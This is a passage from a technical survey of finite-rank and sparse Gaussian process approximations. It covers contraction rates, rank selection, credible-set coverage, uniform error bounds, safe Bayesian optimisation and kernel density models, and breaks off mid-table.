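Most of the proof is short. The posterior mean is a combination of the first m eigenfunctions, so its squared error is at least the sum of θ_j² over j > m. It remains to find a function that is smooth enough to belong to the class but has a large tail. Choose a number p between 2rβ/d and 2β/(d+2β), which is possible exactly because r is below the threshold, and set

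θ_j = j^(−(1+p/r)/2)

The sum of j^(2β/d) θ_j² is finite because p/r exceeds 2β/d. The tail beyond m is of order m^(−p/r) = n^(−p), which shrinks more slowly than the minimax rate for squared error.

For example, with β = d = 1 and r = ¼, p can be 0.6 and the coefficients are j^(−1.7). The squared error then falls no faster than n^(−0.6), although n^(−0.67) is possible. This difference is small in practice, a factor of 2.5 at a million observations, ignoring constants. The factor approaches 10 as p approaches 0.5, so the loss depends heavily on the function.

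The theorem also covers the whole posterior, which could in principle put probability near f₀ even when its mean is far away. If the omitted eigenvalues have a small sum, the posterior stays close to the span of the first m functions and misses the tail of f₀. If their sum is large, the posterior spreads too widely to concentrate around any function, including zero, though the proof shows this only for infinitely many sample sizes, not for every large n.

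Different basis functions would not avoid the problem. By the Kolmogorov-width result, any fixed set of m basis functions has a worst-case squared error of at least (m+1)^(−2β/d) over functions whose weighted sum of squared coefficients is at most 1.

### Learning the function and copying the posterior

The exact posterior leaves some uncertainty about f₀, so an approximation can differ from it noticeably and still converge to f₀ at the same rate. For a Matérn kernel and outputs drawn from the prior, keeping the expected KL divergence small requires a rank of order n^(d/(2α)). Learning a function with β = α at the minimax rate requires a rank of order only n^(d/(d+2α)). The table gives both ranks for α = 5/2, ignoring constants.

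| Input dimension d | Power of n, small KL divergence | Power of n, minimax rate | Rank at n = 1,000,000, small KL divergence | Rank at n = 1,000,000, minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 250 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4,000 | 180 |

At the smaller rank, the average prior variance that the features leave unexplained is m^(−2α/d), which equals n^(−2α/(d+2α)). This is the same order as the exact posterior's squared error, so the approximation increases the error by at most a constant factor. The divergence sums the unexplained variance over all n data points, and that sum grows as n^(d/(d+2α)).

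Nieman and colleagues showed why such a large divergence does not worsen the contraction rate. Under the exact posterior, functions farther than Mε_n from f₀ have probability at most about exp(−cM²nε_n²), for some constant c. Under the approximation, their probability is then at most about twice the divergence divided by cM²nε_n². If the divergence is of order nε_n², this bound is a constant divided by M², which goes to zero as M grows.

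Their simulations agree with this account. They used a Matérn kernel with α = 0.6, one input variable and a rank of n^(1/(1+2α)), and averaged the divergence over 100 repetitions. It was 14.7 at n = 100, 25.2 at n = 300, 42.1 at n = 1,000 and 68.9 at n = 3,000. From the first sample size to the last, both the predicted growth, 30^0.455, and the measured growth are a factor of 4.7. At n = 3,000, a rank of 40 gave a posterior mean slightly smoother than the exact one, while a rank of 10 smoothed away much of the function. The growing divergence does not establish whether the approximate credible sets are reliable. That needs a separate argument.

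For a squared-exponential kernel with a fixed length-scale, copying the posterior can take fewer features than learning the true function. In the earlier one-dimensional example with σ = 0.1 and a million observations, 22 features brought the expected divergence below 0.1. But any 22 basis functions have a worst-case squared error of at least 1/23², or 0.0019, over functions with β = 1. With 585 functions, the balance formula gives 0.000009, about 200 times less. The posterior that the 22 features copy is itself poorly suited to such functions, because the prior concentrates on functions far smoother than f₀.

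Shortening the length-scale as n grows corrects this. For one input variable with a Gaussian distribution, Nieman and colleagues shrink it as n^(−1/(1+2β)). A rank of order n^(1/(1+2β)) log n is then enough to reach the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. In a simulation with n = 5,000 and β = 0.8, the approximation was almost indistinguishable from the exact posterior at rank 80. At rank 40, its mean was too smooth but still a reasonable estimate.

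### Choosing the rank when β is unknown

All of these thresholds depend on β, which a user rarely knows. Suppose the true function has one variable and β = 1, with n = 1,000,000 and σ = 1. A user who assumed β = 2 would choose a rank of 21, and the worst-case squared error would be 0.0023, twelve times the minimum.

One solution is to infer the rank from the data. Kim, Bhattacharya and Pati (2026), in *Adaptive Resolution for Finite-Rank Gaussian Processes*, place a regular grid with N intervals per dimension over the input region. Each of the (N+1)^d grid points has a "hat" function, which equals 1 at that point and falls to 0 at its neighbours. Their interpolation method draws a function from an ordinary Gaussian process and uses its values at the grid points as the coefficients of the hat functions. In one dimension, the model therefore joins those values with straight lines. They put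 priors on both N, which determines the rank, and the length-scale of the squared-exponential kernel.

The posterior contracts at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every β > 0 without using the value of β. The prior on N must put enough probability on fine grids, and a prior proportional to 1/N² does. The theorem doesn't require the prior to penalize very fine grids. This makes sense because refining the grid brings the model closer to the original Gaussian process, whose kernel already shrinks fine detail.

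However, a model can reach the optimal rate with a higher rank than necessary. Hat functions join points with straight lines, which leaves an error of order 1/N² even for very smooth functions, so smoothness beyond β = 2 doesn't improve that order. With d = 1 and β = 4, hat functions need N of order n^0.22 to match the minimax rate, while a basis that can exploit all four derivatives needs n^0.11. At a million observations, ignoring constants, that is about 22 functions instead of 5.

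The second method of Kim and colleagues approximates a Matérn process through a stochastic partial differential equation, a differential equation driven by random noise. Its matrices are mostly zeros, which speeds up the calculation, but its guarantee is weaker. The theorem lets the method learn N from the data, but requires a length-scale calculated from β and a Matérn prior smoother than the true function. Whether the method can learn both N and the length-scale remains open. Kim and colleagues let it learn both in their simulations, so the theorem does not cover those results.

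The one-dimensional experiments used a rough function (β = 0.7) and a smoother one (β = 2.5), each repeated 20 times. Both methods had errors close to those of the corresponding exact Gaussian processes. The posterior moved towards finer grids as n increased for the rough function, but put more weight on coarse grids for the smooth one. In two dimensions, where the true function had a crease, fixed grids did well or badly depending on N. The adaptive version came close to the better fixed grids at each sample size.

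Computing time limits this approach to a few input variables. The interpolation method takes time proportional to n + (N+1)^(3d) at each sampling step, and the simulations used 5,000 steps. With five inputs and ten grid points per dimension, there are 100,000 coefficients, and (N+1)^(3d) is 10^15. Kim and colleagues suggest modelling the function as a sum of one-dimensional functions instead, but they have no contraction theorem for that version.

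### Neighbours instead of basis functions

Another way to simplify the kernel matrix K, besides lowering its rank, is to make it sparse. Kassi, Stankewitz and Szabó (2026), in *Posterior contraction rates for banded approximations of Gaussian processes*, keep the entries of K for pairs of inputs within a radius r of each other and set the rest to zero. With one input variable and sorted data, the remaining entries form a band along the diagonal. The resulting matrix usually has a high rank but few non-zero entries, and an iterative solver can exploit this sparsity.

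For the squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of n^(−1/(d+2β)), a neighbourhood radius slightly larger than the length-scale is enough to reach the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. Each input then has about n^(2β/(d+2β)) neighbours, again up to logarithmic factors. This number times the low-rank threshold, n^(d/(d+2β)), is n, so problems that need fewer basis functions need more neighbours. With d = β = 1 and a million observations, the thresholds are about 100 basis functions and 10,000 neighbours. Smoother functions need more neighbours because distant observations carry more information about them.

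Banding needs fewer neighbours in higher dimensions, where low-rank methods struggle, but the theorem requires β to be larger than d/2, so the number of neighbours always grows faster than √n. The solver also takes many iterations. Kassi and colleagues cite an iteration count of order n^(d/(d+2β)) for related iterative approximations, and if the banded matrix needs as many, the total time is of order n². A low-rank method with ready-made features takes time of order nm², which is less than n² whenever β exceeds d/2.

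With this kernel, learning the function and copying the posterior require almost the same radius. If β exceeds d/2 + 1, a radius smaller than the length-scale by only a logarithmic factor makes the error of the posterior mean too large by a power of n. For kernels that fall off slowly with distance, the two requirements can differ by a power of n, as they do for low-rank approximations with Matérn kernels.

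Kassi and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations of a Brownian path, which is slightly too rough for their theorem. With 225 neighbours, the approximate posterior covariance was not numerically valid, which cannot happen in Titsias's method. With 270 it was valid but inaccurate, and with 400 it was almost indistinguishable from the exact posterior. Matérn kernels needed 947 neighbours at α = 5/2 and 2,245 at α = 3/2. At α = ½, which matches the smoothness of the path, even 9,500 were too few. This failure follows from their formula, under which a Matérn prior with α = β needs a number of neighbours proportional to n.

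The best radius depends on β, as the best rank does. The banded method does not yet have an equivalent of the prior on N, and Kassi and colleagues leave choosing the radius from data to future work.

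## When can the model's stated uncertainty be trusted?

An approximate posterior can converge to the true function at the best possible rate and still give intervals that rarely contain it. Whether the intervals are reliable depends mainly on the prior's assumptions about detail that the basis functions leave out or that noise hides. The data can only partly correct these assumptions.

### Two models of rank five

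Suppose the true function is a Brownian path on [0, 1], and a user has 1,000 evenly spaced observations of it with noise variance σ² = 0.01. The user keeps only the first five sine waves of the Mercer expansion, which account for 96% of the prior variance. The omitted waves have a total variance of 0.020.

If the user truncates the prior, the model contains only combinations of five waves, and 1,000 observations determine the five coefficients almost exactly. The average posterior variance is about σ²m/n, or 0.00005, but the average squared error is about 0.020, 400 times larger. At an input where both are average, the 95% interval extends 0.014 on either side of the mean and the typical error is 0.14, so the interval contains the function about 8% of the time. More data lowers this percentage because the interval keeps shrinking while the error stays about the same.

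Titsias's variational posterior with the same five waves has the same mean, but its variance at x includes an extra term, the sum of λ_j φ_j(x)² over all the omitted waves (Nieman and colleagues give the formula). This term raises the average variance to 0.020, which matches the actual error.

| Rank m | Average variance, truncated prior | Average variance, full prior kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0202 |
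| 20 | 0.00020 | 0.0053 |
| 100 | 0.00079 | 0.0018 |

The exact posterior has an average variance of 0.0016. At rank 100, the variational posterior's variance is close to that, while the truncated prior still gives a variance less than half its squared error. However, the term added in the variational posterior estimates the missing detail from the prior, and the data do not affect it. If the true function has more fine detail than is typical under the prior, the variance is still too small.

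### Counting unfinished computation

A variational approximation that keeps the full prior can still be overconfident relative to the exact posterior. In the two-point example with one inducing input at x = 1, the variational variance at that input was 0.29, slightly below the exact variance of 0.31. Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, proved that the variational variance is never below the exact variance if the features are eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K.

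Wenger and colleagues designed a method in 2022 that rules it out for any choice of features. Their paper, *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, treats an approximation as an exact calculation that stopped early. The user chooses an n-by-m matrix S, and each column defines one weighted sum of the observations. The method then replaces (K + σ²I)⁻¹ in the formulas for the posterior with

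C = S (Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹ Sᵀ

The resulting variance equals the exact posterior variance plus a non-negative term, the computational uncertainty, which falls to zero as S gains columns. For example, if we summarise the two observations by their sum, S is a single column of ones and the variance at x = 0 is 0.4375. The exact posterior variance is 0.3125 of this, and the other 0.125 is computational uncertainty that would disappear if the computation used both observations separately.

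This works because the approximation is the exact posterior given only the m sums, and having less information cannot reduce the variance. A 2024 successor, *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, requires most entries of S to be zero, which makes the computation time linear in n, and learns the nonzero entries along with the kernel's parameters. Wenger and colleagues used it to train on 1.8 million observations. These methods protect against errors in the computation, but not against a badly chosen prior.

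### When credible sets contain the true function

To study coverage, Nieman and colleagues use a credible ball, which contains all functions within some root-mean-square distance of the variational posterior mean. The radius is just large enough for the posterior to give the ball a probability of, say, 95%. They proved that the squared radius is of the same order as the posterior spread

(1/n) Σ_(j≤m) ν_j + Σ_(j>m) λ_j

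where the ν_j are the shrinkage factors from the last section. The ball contains f₀ if the posterior mean is closer to f₀ than this radius. The variance of the mean is never larger than the spread, so coverage depends on the ratio of squared bias to spread:

- If the ratio goes to zero as n grows, coverage tends to 100%.
- If the ratio stays bounded, coverage tends to 100% once the user multiplies the radius by a factor that grows with n, however slowly.
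- If the ratio goes to infinity, coverage tends to zero, and multiplying the radius by a constant doesn't help.

For a Matérn-type prior with smoothness α, the ratio stays bounded whenever α is at most β, the smoothness of the true function. If the prior is smoother than the true function, then for some functions coverage tends to zero at any rank the theorem allows. With one input variable, α = 1, β = ½, σ = 1 and a million observations, a model with 100 features has a credible ball of radius about 0.012, but the part of the function those features leave out can be as large as 0.1.

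A low rank can improve coverage by making the credible ball larger, even though it slows learning. In an extreme case, the eigenvalues are exp(−τj^(1/d)), with τ shrinking as n grows so that the prior suits rougher functions. If the rank is below the threshold for optimal learning, coverage tends to 100% for every bounded function, whatever its smoothness, because the omitted eigenvalues add up to a number that grows with n and the ball eventually contains any given bounded function. Coverage is therefore only useful when reported with the size of the ball.

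Nieman and colleagues illustrated the theory with 2,500 observations of a function with β = ½ and a matching prior, for which the threshold is 50 features. They compared eigenfunctions, eigenvectors of K and two kinds of inducing points. With 30 features, the 95% bands were much too wide. With 60 features, the bands were close to those of the exact posterior for every method except randomly chosen inducing points. The bands contained the true function at both ranks. One plotted dataset doesn't measure coverage, though, and the theorem is about balls of functions, while the plotted bands are intervals at each input.

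Travis and Ray proved results for intervals at a single input. Their prior is a Brownian motion, rescaled to have smoothness α between 0 and 1, and their features are the leading eigenvectors of K. If the true function is smoother than the prior and there are enough features, a 95% interval has long-run coverage of 99.4%. Coverage exceeds 95% because half of the posterior variance allows for noise in the data and the other half for bias, which is negligible in this case. If the function and the prior are equally smooth, long-run coverage can be anywhere from nearly zero to 99.4%, depending on the function. If the function is rougher than the prior, coverage can fall to zero.

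A simulation with 500 repetitions then computed 90% intervals at x = ½, where the function |x − ½|^β is sharpest. The theorem does not cover the Matérn or squared-exponential kernels.

| True smoothness β | Prior smoothness α | Observations | Brownian prior | Matérn | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 500 | 25% | 47% | 71% |

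With its length-scale set to suit functions of smoothness α, the squared-exponential kernel gave much wider intervals than the Brownian prior. In every case, the sparse posterior, which used between 178 and 316 features, had the same coverage as the exact posterior to the nearest percent. The bad results in the last row therefore come from the prior, and a higher rank would not improve them.

The intervals can be reliable even when the KL divergence from the exact posterior goes to infinity. For α = β = 1, the coverage theorem needs somewhat more than √n features, while preventing the divergence from growing takes about n^(2/3). With a million observations, ignoring constants, these are about 1,000 and 10,000 features.

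### Fitting the length-scale to the data

These theorems assume a prior fixed in advance, but most users choose the length-scale by maximising the evidence p(y). Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, showed that the coverage of the credible ball can then tend to zero as n grows, using a prior closely modelled on the squared-exponential kernel. This happens for every self-similar function, meaning one whose squared coefficients stay between two constant multiples of j^(−1−2β), even if the user multiplies the ball's radius by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n).

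The fitted length-scale is too long by a logarithmic factor, so the model smooths too much. This makes predictions only slightly less accurate, but the credible ball shrinks slightly faster than the minimax rate and no longer contains the true function. This problem doesn't arise for very smooth functions, whose coefficients fall exponentially.

Hadji and Szábo propose two corrections. One multiplies the radius of the ball by a constant times log n, and the other shortens the fitted length-scale by a factor of log n. They tested both in ordinary regression with a squared-exponential kernel and 95% intervals, repeating the experiment 100 times. The table gives coverage at n = 1,000 for two inputs, including the one where the function is highest.

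| Method | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at the peak | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted length-scale | 57% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Intervals widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Length-scale shortened by log n | 97% | 50% | 0.43 |

Hadji and Szábo recommend shortening the length-scale rather than widening the intervals, because the widened intervals are too large to be informative. But with the shorter length-scale, the intervals still miss the peak half the time, and Hadji and Szábo's theorem does not apply to intervals at single points. With the fitted length-scale, the intervals covered the peak only 1% of the time at 100 observations, so the problem is not limited to very large datasets.

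### Why confidence sets cannot adapt freely

Improving the fitting method cannot solve this completely. Statisticians call a confidence set honest if it has the stated coverage for every function under consideration. Ideally, an honest set would also be adaptive, meaning small when the true function is smooth and large when it is rough. In general, no method, Bayesian or not, can produce sets that are both honest and adaptive over a wide range of smoothness.

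To see why, take one input variable, σ = 1 and a million observations. Let f be a smooth function with β = 2. The best root-mean-square error for such functions is about 0.005, so an adaptive set should have a radius of about that size. Now add 10,000 waves to f, each with coefficient ±0.0001 and the sign chosen at random. The new function g differs from f by 0.01 and is much rougher, but it still counts as a function of moderate size with β = ½.

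The data cannot reliably distinguish f from g. Each estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.001, ten times the coefficient itself. Combining the estimates hardly helps, because the extra waves raise the sum of the squared estimates by 0.0001, while noise alone makes this sum vary by about 0.00014. A small set around f will therefore miss g, so an honest set has to be large even when the truth is f.

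Theorems about adaptive sets avoid this problem by excluding functions like g. Besides self-similar functions, Hadji and Szabó consider "polished tail" functions. For these, the sum of the squared coefficients beyond any large index N is at most a constant times the sum between N and ρN, for some fixed ρ. The coefficients we can estimate then limit the total size of those hidden by noise. This may be a reasonable assumption, but we cannot confirm it from the data, because it concerns coefficients too small to distinguish from noise.

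### Bounds that hold at every input

Engineers often need a guarantee for one fixed function at all inputs at once, including inputs that an algorithm chose after seeing earlier results. The RKHS norm makes this possible. Suppose ‖f₀‖ is at most a known number B, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every x and after every observation is at most the posterior standard deviation at x times

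B + (R/σ) √(log det(I + K/σ²) + 2 log(1/δ))

The first term accounts for the bias and the second for the noise. Half of the log-determinant is the information gain, which measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty about the function.

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) introduced bounds of this kind to analyse an algorithm that searches for a function's maximum. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) reduced the constants, but their formula still used the largest information gain that any choice of inputs could produce. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) replaced that largest gain with a determinant computed from the actual data. The formula above follows from a thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori (2013) and is at least as tight.

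In the two-point example, the determinant is 8. For R = σ, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 2 + 2.84 = 4.84, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval, and the prediction at x = 2 is 0.69 ± 4.4. The log-determinant grows with the amount of data. In the one-dimensional squared-exponential example with σ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the log-determinant is about 100, which makes the noise term alone about 10.

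The bound can be practical for smaller datasets. Fiedler and colleagues drew 50 functions from an RKHS and generated 10,000 datasets of 50 observations for each. The multipliers were between 4.2 and 5.0, and the bounds held every time, even at δ = 0.1. The same bounds also hold if the model's squared-exponential kernel has a shorter length-scale than the true one, but they can fail if it has a longer one. When the model used 0.5 and the true length-scale was 0.2, the bound failed more often than the permitted 1% of the time for 6 of the 50 functions. A version of the theorem that allows for a wrong kernel gave intervals that contained every function, but they were about 95 wide on average, while the standard interval could be at most 10 wide.

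The bound for a finite-rank model needs one more term. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) adds one for the largest gap between the true function and its projection onto the model's functions. The bound still requires B.

Some algorithms widen the posterior without computing such a bound. Thompson sampling draws a function from the posterior and measures next where that function is highest. Existing proofs for it require inflating the posterior variance. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) gives this inflation a Bayesian interpretation. Dividing the posterior variance by a number a below 1 is the same as dividing the prior variance by a and raising the likelihood to the power a, which gives the data less weight. The paper's proof requires a to be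 smaller than 1/(nε_n²), where ε_n is the contraction rate. With one input variable and α = β = 1, that means inflating the variance at least tenfold at n = 1,000, ignoring constants.

### The unknown norm and safe exploration

The weak point of the uniform bounds is B, the assumed bound on the function's norm. Measurements can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper one, because a narrow bump between two data points raises the norm without changing any observation. The norm is also hard to judge from experience. For the Brownian kernel, the squared norm is the integral of the squared slope, so a sine ripple with an amplitude of 0.1 has a norm of 0.44 if it completes one cycle between 0 and 1, and 22 if it completes fifty.

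This matters most in safe exploration. The SafeOpt algorithm, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the best settings of a system without trying any whose performance is below a safety threshold. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and adds others only when the lower confidence bound on performance, together with a limit on how fast performance can change between settings, implies that they are safe. If the confidence bound is wrong, the algorithm may try an unsafe setting.

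Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a convenient number such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with an RKHS norm of 10 and counted the runs that tried an unsafe input.

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
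| Theoretical, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |
| Theoretical, with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

With the wrong bound on the norm, the algorithm failed in 13% of runs, although the theorem appeared to limit failures to 1%. Choosing a huge bound to be cautious makes the intervals so wide that the algorithm cannot certify any new input as safe and stops exploring. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on a numerical bound for the norm.

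One response is to estimate the norm from the data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) deliberately overestimate it and prove a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. But the data can't rule out a bump away from the sampled points, so any such guarantee has to assume something about which functions are plausible.

Fiedler and colleagues instead remove the norm from the safety rule. Their algorithm needs a limit L on the function's slope and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at one input, it treats another input at distance r as safe only if y − E − Lr is at least the threshold. With y = 5, E = 0.5, L = 2 and a threshold of 3, the rule certifies every input within a distance of 0.75. The algorithm uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe input to try next, so a bad kernel can slow the search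 but can't make it unsafe.

This seems the better approach where failures have serious consequences, because engineers often know how fast a quantity can change. But the guarantee doesn't cover Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and it fails if L is too small. SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best safely reachable input also no longer applies.

### When new inputs differ from the training data

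Except for the results for single inputs and the uniform bounds, the guarantees in this section apply to the average error over the training inputs. A model with a mean squared error of 0.01 over those inputs could still have an error of 10 in a region that contains one in ten thousand of them.

If the training inputs have density p and the new inputs have density q, the mean squared error on the new inputs is at most the largest value of q/p times the mean squared error under p. This follows from writing q as (q/p) × p in the integral of the squared error times q. For example, if the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the new ones are uniform on [0.9, 1], the largest ratio is 10, so a mean squared error of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.1.

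The bound gives no guarantee if new inputs can fall where the training distribution had no mass, because the ratio q/p of the new input density to the training density is then infinite. The ratio can also be unbounded when both distributions cover the whole line. If the inputs change from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 to one with mean 1 and the same variance, q/p equals exp(x − ½), which grows without limit as x increases. Narrowing the Gaussian without moving its mean keeps the ratio bounded, and halving the standard deviation gives a maximum of 2.

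Far from the data, the predictive variance of a Gaussian process that keeps its full prior returns to the prior variance. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's intervals contain the true function. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues took measurements only at inputs between 0 and 1, then checked the intervals at inputs from −2 to 2, for functions with norm 10. Intervals of two standard deviations failed to contain the whole function in 27% of datasets on average. Well away from the measurements, such an interval is 0 ± 2, while a function with norm 10 can reach values as high as 10. The uniform bound with a correct B remains valid there, but it is no tighter than the limit that B alone places on |f₀(x)|.

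## Do the guarantees extend to learned probability distributions?

Regression with Gaussian noise is a special case of learning a probability distribution. It assumes that the output at x is Gaussian with a known variance, so only the mean is unknown. Often the shape of the distribution is unknown too. Electricity demand on a spring day may have two likely values with little in between, and the next word of a sentence has no mean. Finite-rank models exist for such distributions, and some learn as fast as regression does. But each method limits the rank of a different object. A learned distribution can also be close to the true one in the distance that a theorem bounds and still give badly wrong probabilities for rare events.

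### Densities built from squares

A probability density must be non-negative and integrate to one. The usual finite-rank model, a weighted sum of m basis functions, can dip below zero. Positive semidefinite (PSD) models avoid this by taking the form

p(x) = φ(x)ᵀ M φ(x)

where φ(x) is a vector of features and M is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that vᵀMv is never negative for any vector v. Setting v = φ(x) shows that p(x) cannot be negative. Equivalently, p is a sum of squares of ordinary linear models.

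*PSD Representations for Effective Probability Models* (Rudi and Ciliberto, 2021) develops the theory for the squared-exponential kernel. The model is the double sum of A_ij k(x, x_i) k(x, x_j) over m centres x_1, …, x_m, where A is positive semidefinite. For example, suppose k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²), the centres are 0 and 2, and A has diagonal entries 1 and ¼ and off-diagonal entries −½. The model is then the square of exp(−x²) − ½ exp(−(x − 2)²). Expanding the square gives three Gaussian bumps, centred at 0, 2 and 1, with weights 1, ¼ and −0.135. The paper gives the last weight as −1/e, an error that would make the function negative near x = 1. The model falls to exactly zero at x ≈ 1.17, which no mixture of Gaussians with positive weights can do. Dividing the model by its integral, 1.40, turns it into a density.

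The integral has a simple formula because the product of two Gaussian bumps is another Gaussian bump, centred halfway between them. Marginals have a closed form for the same reason. Integrating one variable out of a joint density multiplies each A_ij by a kernel value between centres i and j. The entrywise product of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, so the marginal is still a PSD model. The product of two PSD models is also a PSD model, but if each has m centres, the product has m². Rudi and Ciliberto therefore project the product onto fewer centres and prove that order m centres, up to logarithmic factors, are enough.

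Their main theorem says how many centres a density of smoothness β needs. If the density is a sum of finitely many squares of functions with smoothness β, then

m of order ε^(−d/β) (log 1/ε)^(d/2)

centres bring the root of the integrated squared error, called the L2 distance, below ε. Every strictly positive density with β continuous derivatives on a cube satisfies the condition. Apart from the logarithm, this is the number of basis functions that a smooth function needs without any constraint, so non-negativity costs almost nothing. With two variables and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes 100 centres at β = 2 and about 5 at β = 6.

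As in regression, about n^(d/(d+2β)) centres are enough to learn from n samples with an L2 error of order n^(−β/(d+2β)), which is the minimax rate, again up to logarithms. The standard kernel density estimate, an average of positive bumps, cannot achieve a better rate than n^(−2/(4+d)), however smooth the density is. With d = 2, β = 6 and a million samples, these powers of n are 0.0027 and 0.01. But the logarithmic factor in the PSD bound is about 14 at that sample size, so the theorem does not establish an advantage. The user also needs to know β to set the kernel's width and the penalty.

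### Exponentials and the normalising constant

Another way to keep a density positive is to model its logarithm. A kernel exponential family contains the densities

log p(x) = f(x) + log q₀(x) − log Z(f)

where f is any function in an RKHS, q₀ is a fixed reference density and Z(f) is the constant that makes p integrate to one. With a suitable kernel, such models can approximate any continuous density whose ratio to q₀ is bounded and which vanishes at infinity, as *Efficient and principled score estimation with Nyström kernel exponential families* (2017) explains. That approximation result holds in KL divergence and in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

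Z(f) is hard to compute because it is an integral over the whole input space and usually has no formula. Approximating it on a grid with 20 points per dimension would take about 10 trillion points in ten dimensions. Maximum likelihood requires Z(f) for every candidate f. *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013) points out that maximum likelihood also has no well-behaved solution in an infinite-dimensional family, because the likelihood can keep increasing as f develops sharper peaks at the data points.

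Score matching minimises half the average squared difference between the gradients of the true and modelled log densities. This avoids the normalising constant Z(f), because the gradient of log Z(f) with respect to x is zero. For a kernel exponential family, this leads to a linear system with nd unknowns, which a Nyström approximation can shrink. In a conditional density, the constant depends on the conditioning input, so *Kernel Conditional Exponential Family* (2017) uses gradients with respect to the output only.

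However, a small difference in gradients does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Suppose the true density has two Gaussian peaks of variance 1 at −5 and 5 with equal weight, and the model gives them weights of 90% and 10%. The gradients differ only near x = 0, where there are almost no data, so the score-matching error is about 0.000008, but the total variation distance is 0.4. Moving both peaks by 0.1 would change the probabilities far less but raise the score-matching error to 0.005, over 600 times as much.

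### Conditional distributions as a regression problem

A kernel can also represent a distribution by a single function, called the mean embedding, which is the average of k(·, Y) when Y follows that distribution. By the reproducing property, the embedding's inner product with any function g in the RKHS is the mean of g(Y). The distance between two embeddings, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest difference between the means of g(Y) under the two distributions, over all g in the RKHS with norm at most 1. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the MMD also equals the root-mean-square difference when g is drawn from the Gaussian process with the same kernel.

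If the distribution of Y depends on an input x, the distribution's embedding does too. Estimating this conditional mean embedding is a regression whose outputs are the functions k(·, y_i) instead of numbers, and kernel ridge regression gives each observation the same weight as before. In the two-point example, the weights at x = 2 were 1/16 and 5/16, so the estimated mean of g(Y) is g(1)/16 + 5g(2)/16. These weights add up to 3/8 rather than 1, so the estimate is not a probability distribution. With other data, some weights can also be negative.

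Infinite-dimensional outputs do not slow learning. *Optimal Learning Rates for Regularized Conditional Mean Embedding* (Li, Mollenhauer and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under its conditions, the squared MMD averaged over the inputs falls as n^(−b/(b+p)). The j-th eigenvalue of the input kernel falls as j^(−1/p), and b measures how smoothly the embedding changes with x, relative to that kernel. For a Matérn kernel on a bounded region, p is d/(2α+d) and b is 2β/(2α+d), where β is the smoothness of the embedding as a function of x. This gives a rate of n^(−2β/(d+2β)), the same as for ordinary regression. A matching lower bound shows that no method achieves a faster rate when β exceeds d/2.

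Li and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover the case where Y is independent of X, which makes the embedding constant. Constants belong to the RKHS of a Matérn kernel on a bounded region, so this gap seems to matter mainly for kernels whose RKHS excludes them, such as the squared-exponential.

A small MMD guarantees accurate means only for functions of moderate norm. The probability that Y exceeds a threshold is the mean of a step function, which a smooth RKHS does not contain. Under the Brownian-motion kernel, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 has norm 10, so an MMD of 0.01 guarantees the ramp's mean only to within 0.1.

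Low-rank versions approximate the kernel matrices of both the inputs and the outputs. *Low-rank kernel methods for American option pricing* (2026) bounds the extra error this introduces when the trace of what each approximation leaves out is small. The same quantity controlled the KL divergence for inducing points. The bound covers only the distance to the full-rank estimator, so the total error also includes the full-rank estimator's own error.

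### What a rank-2 model loses

The conditional expectation operator covers step functions as well. It takes a function g of the output and returns the function E[g(Y) | X = x] of the input. Its singular values s_0, s_1, s_2, … measure the strength of the dependence between X and Y, through the expansion

p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)) = 1 + s_1 u_1(x) v_1(y) + s_2 u_2(x) v_2(y) + …

where the u_j are orthonormal under the distribution of X and the v_j under that of Y. The leading 1 comes from the constant functions, for which s_0 = 1, and no singular value is larger because averaging cannot increase a function's mean square. The operator has rank one exactly when X and Y are independent.

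Suppose a sensor on a machine reads "low", "high" or "fault", and in the next hour the pressure falls, stays steady or rises. The table compares the true probabilities of these three outcomes with the probabilities from the best rank-2 model.

| Reading | Share of hours | True: falls, steady, rises | Rank 2: falls, steady, rises |
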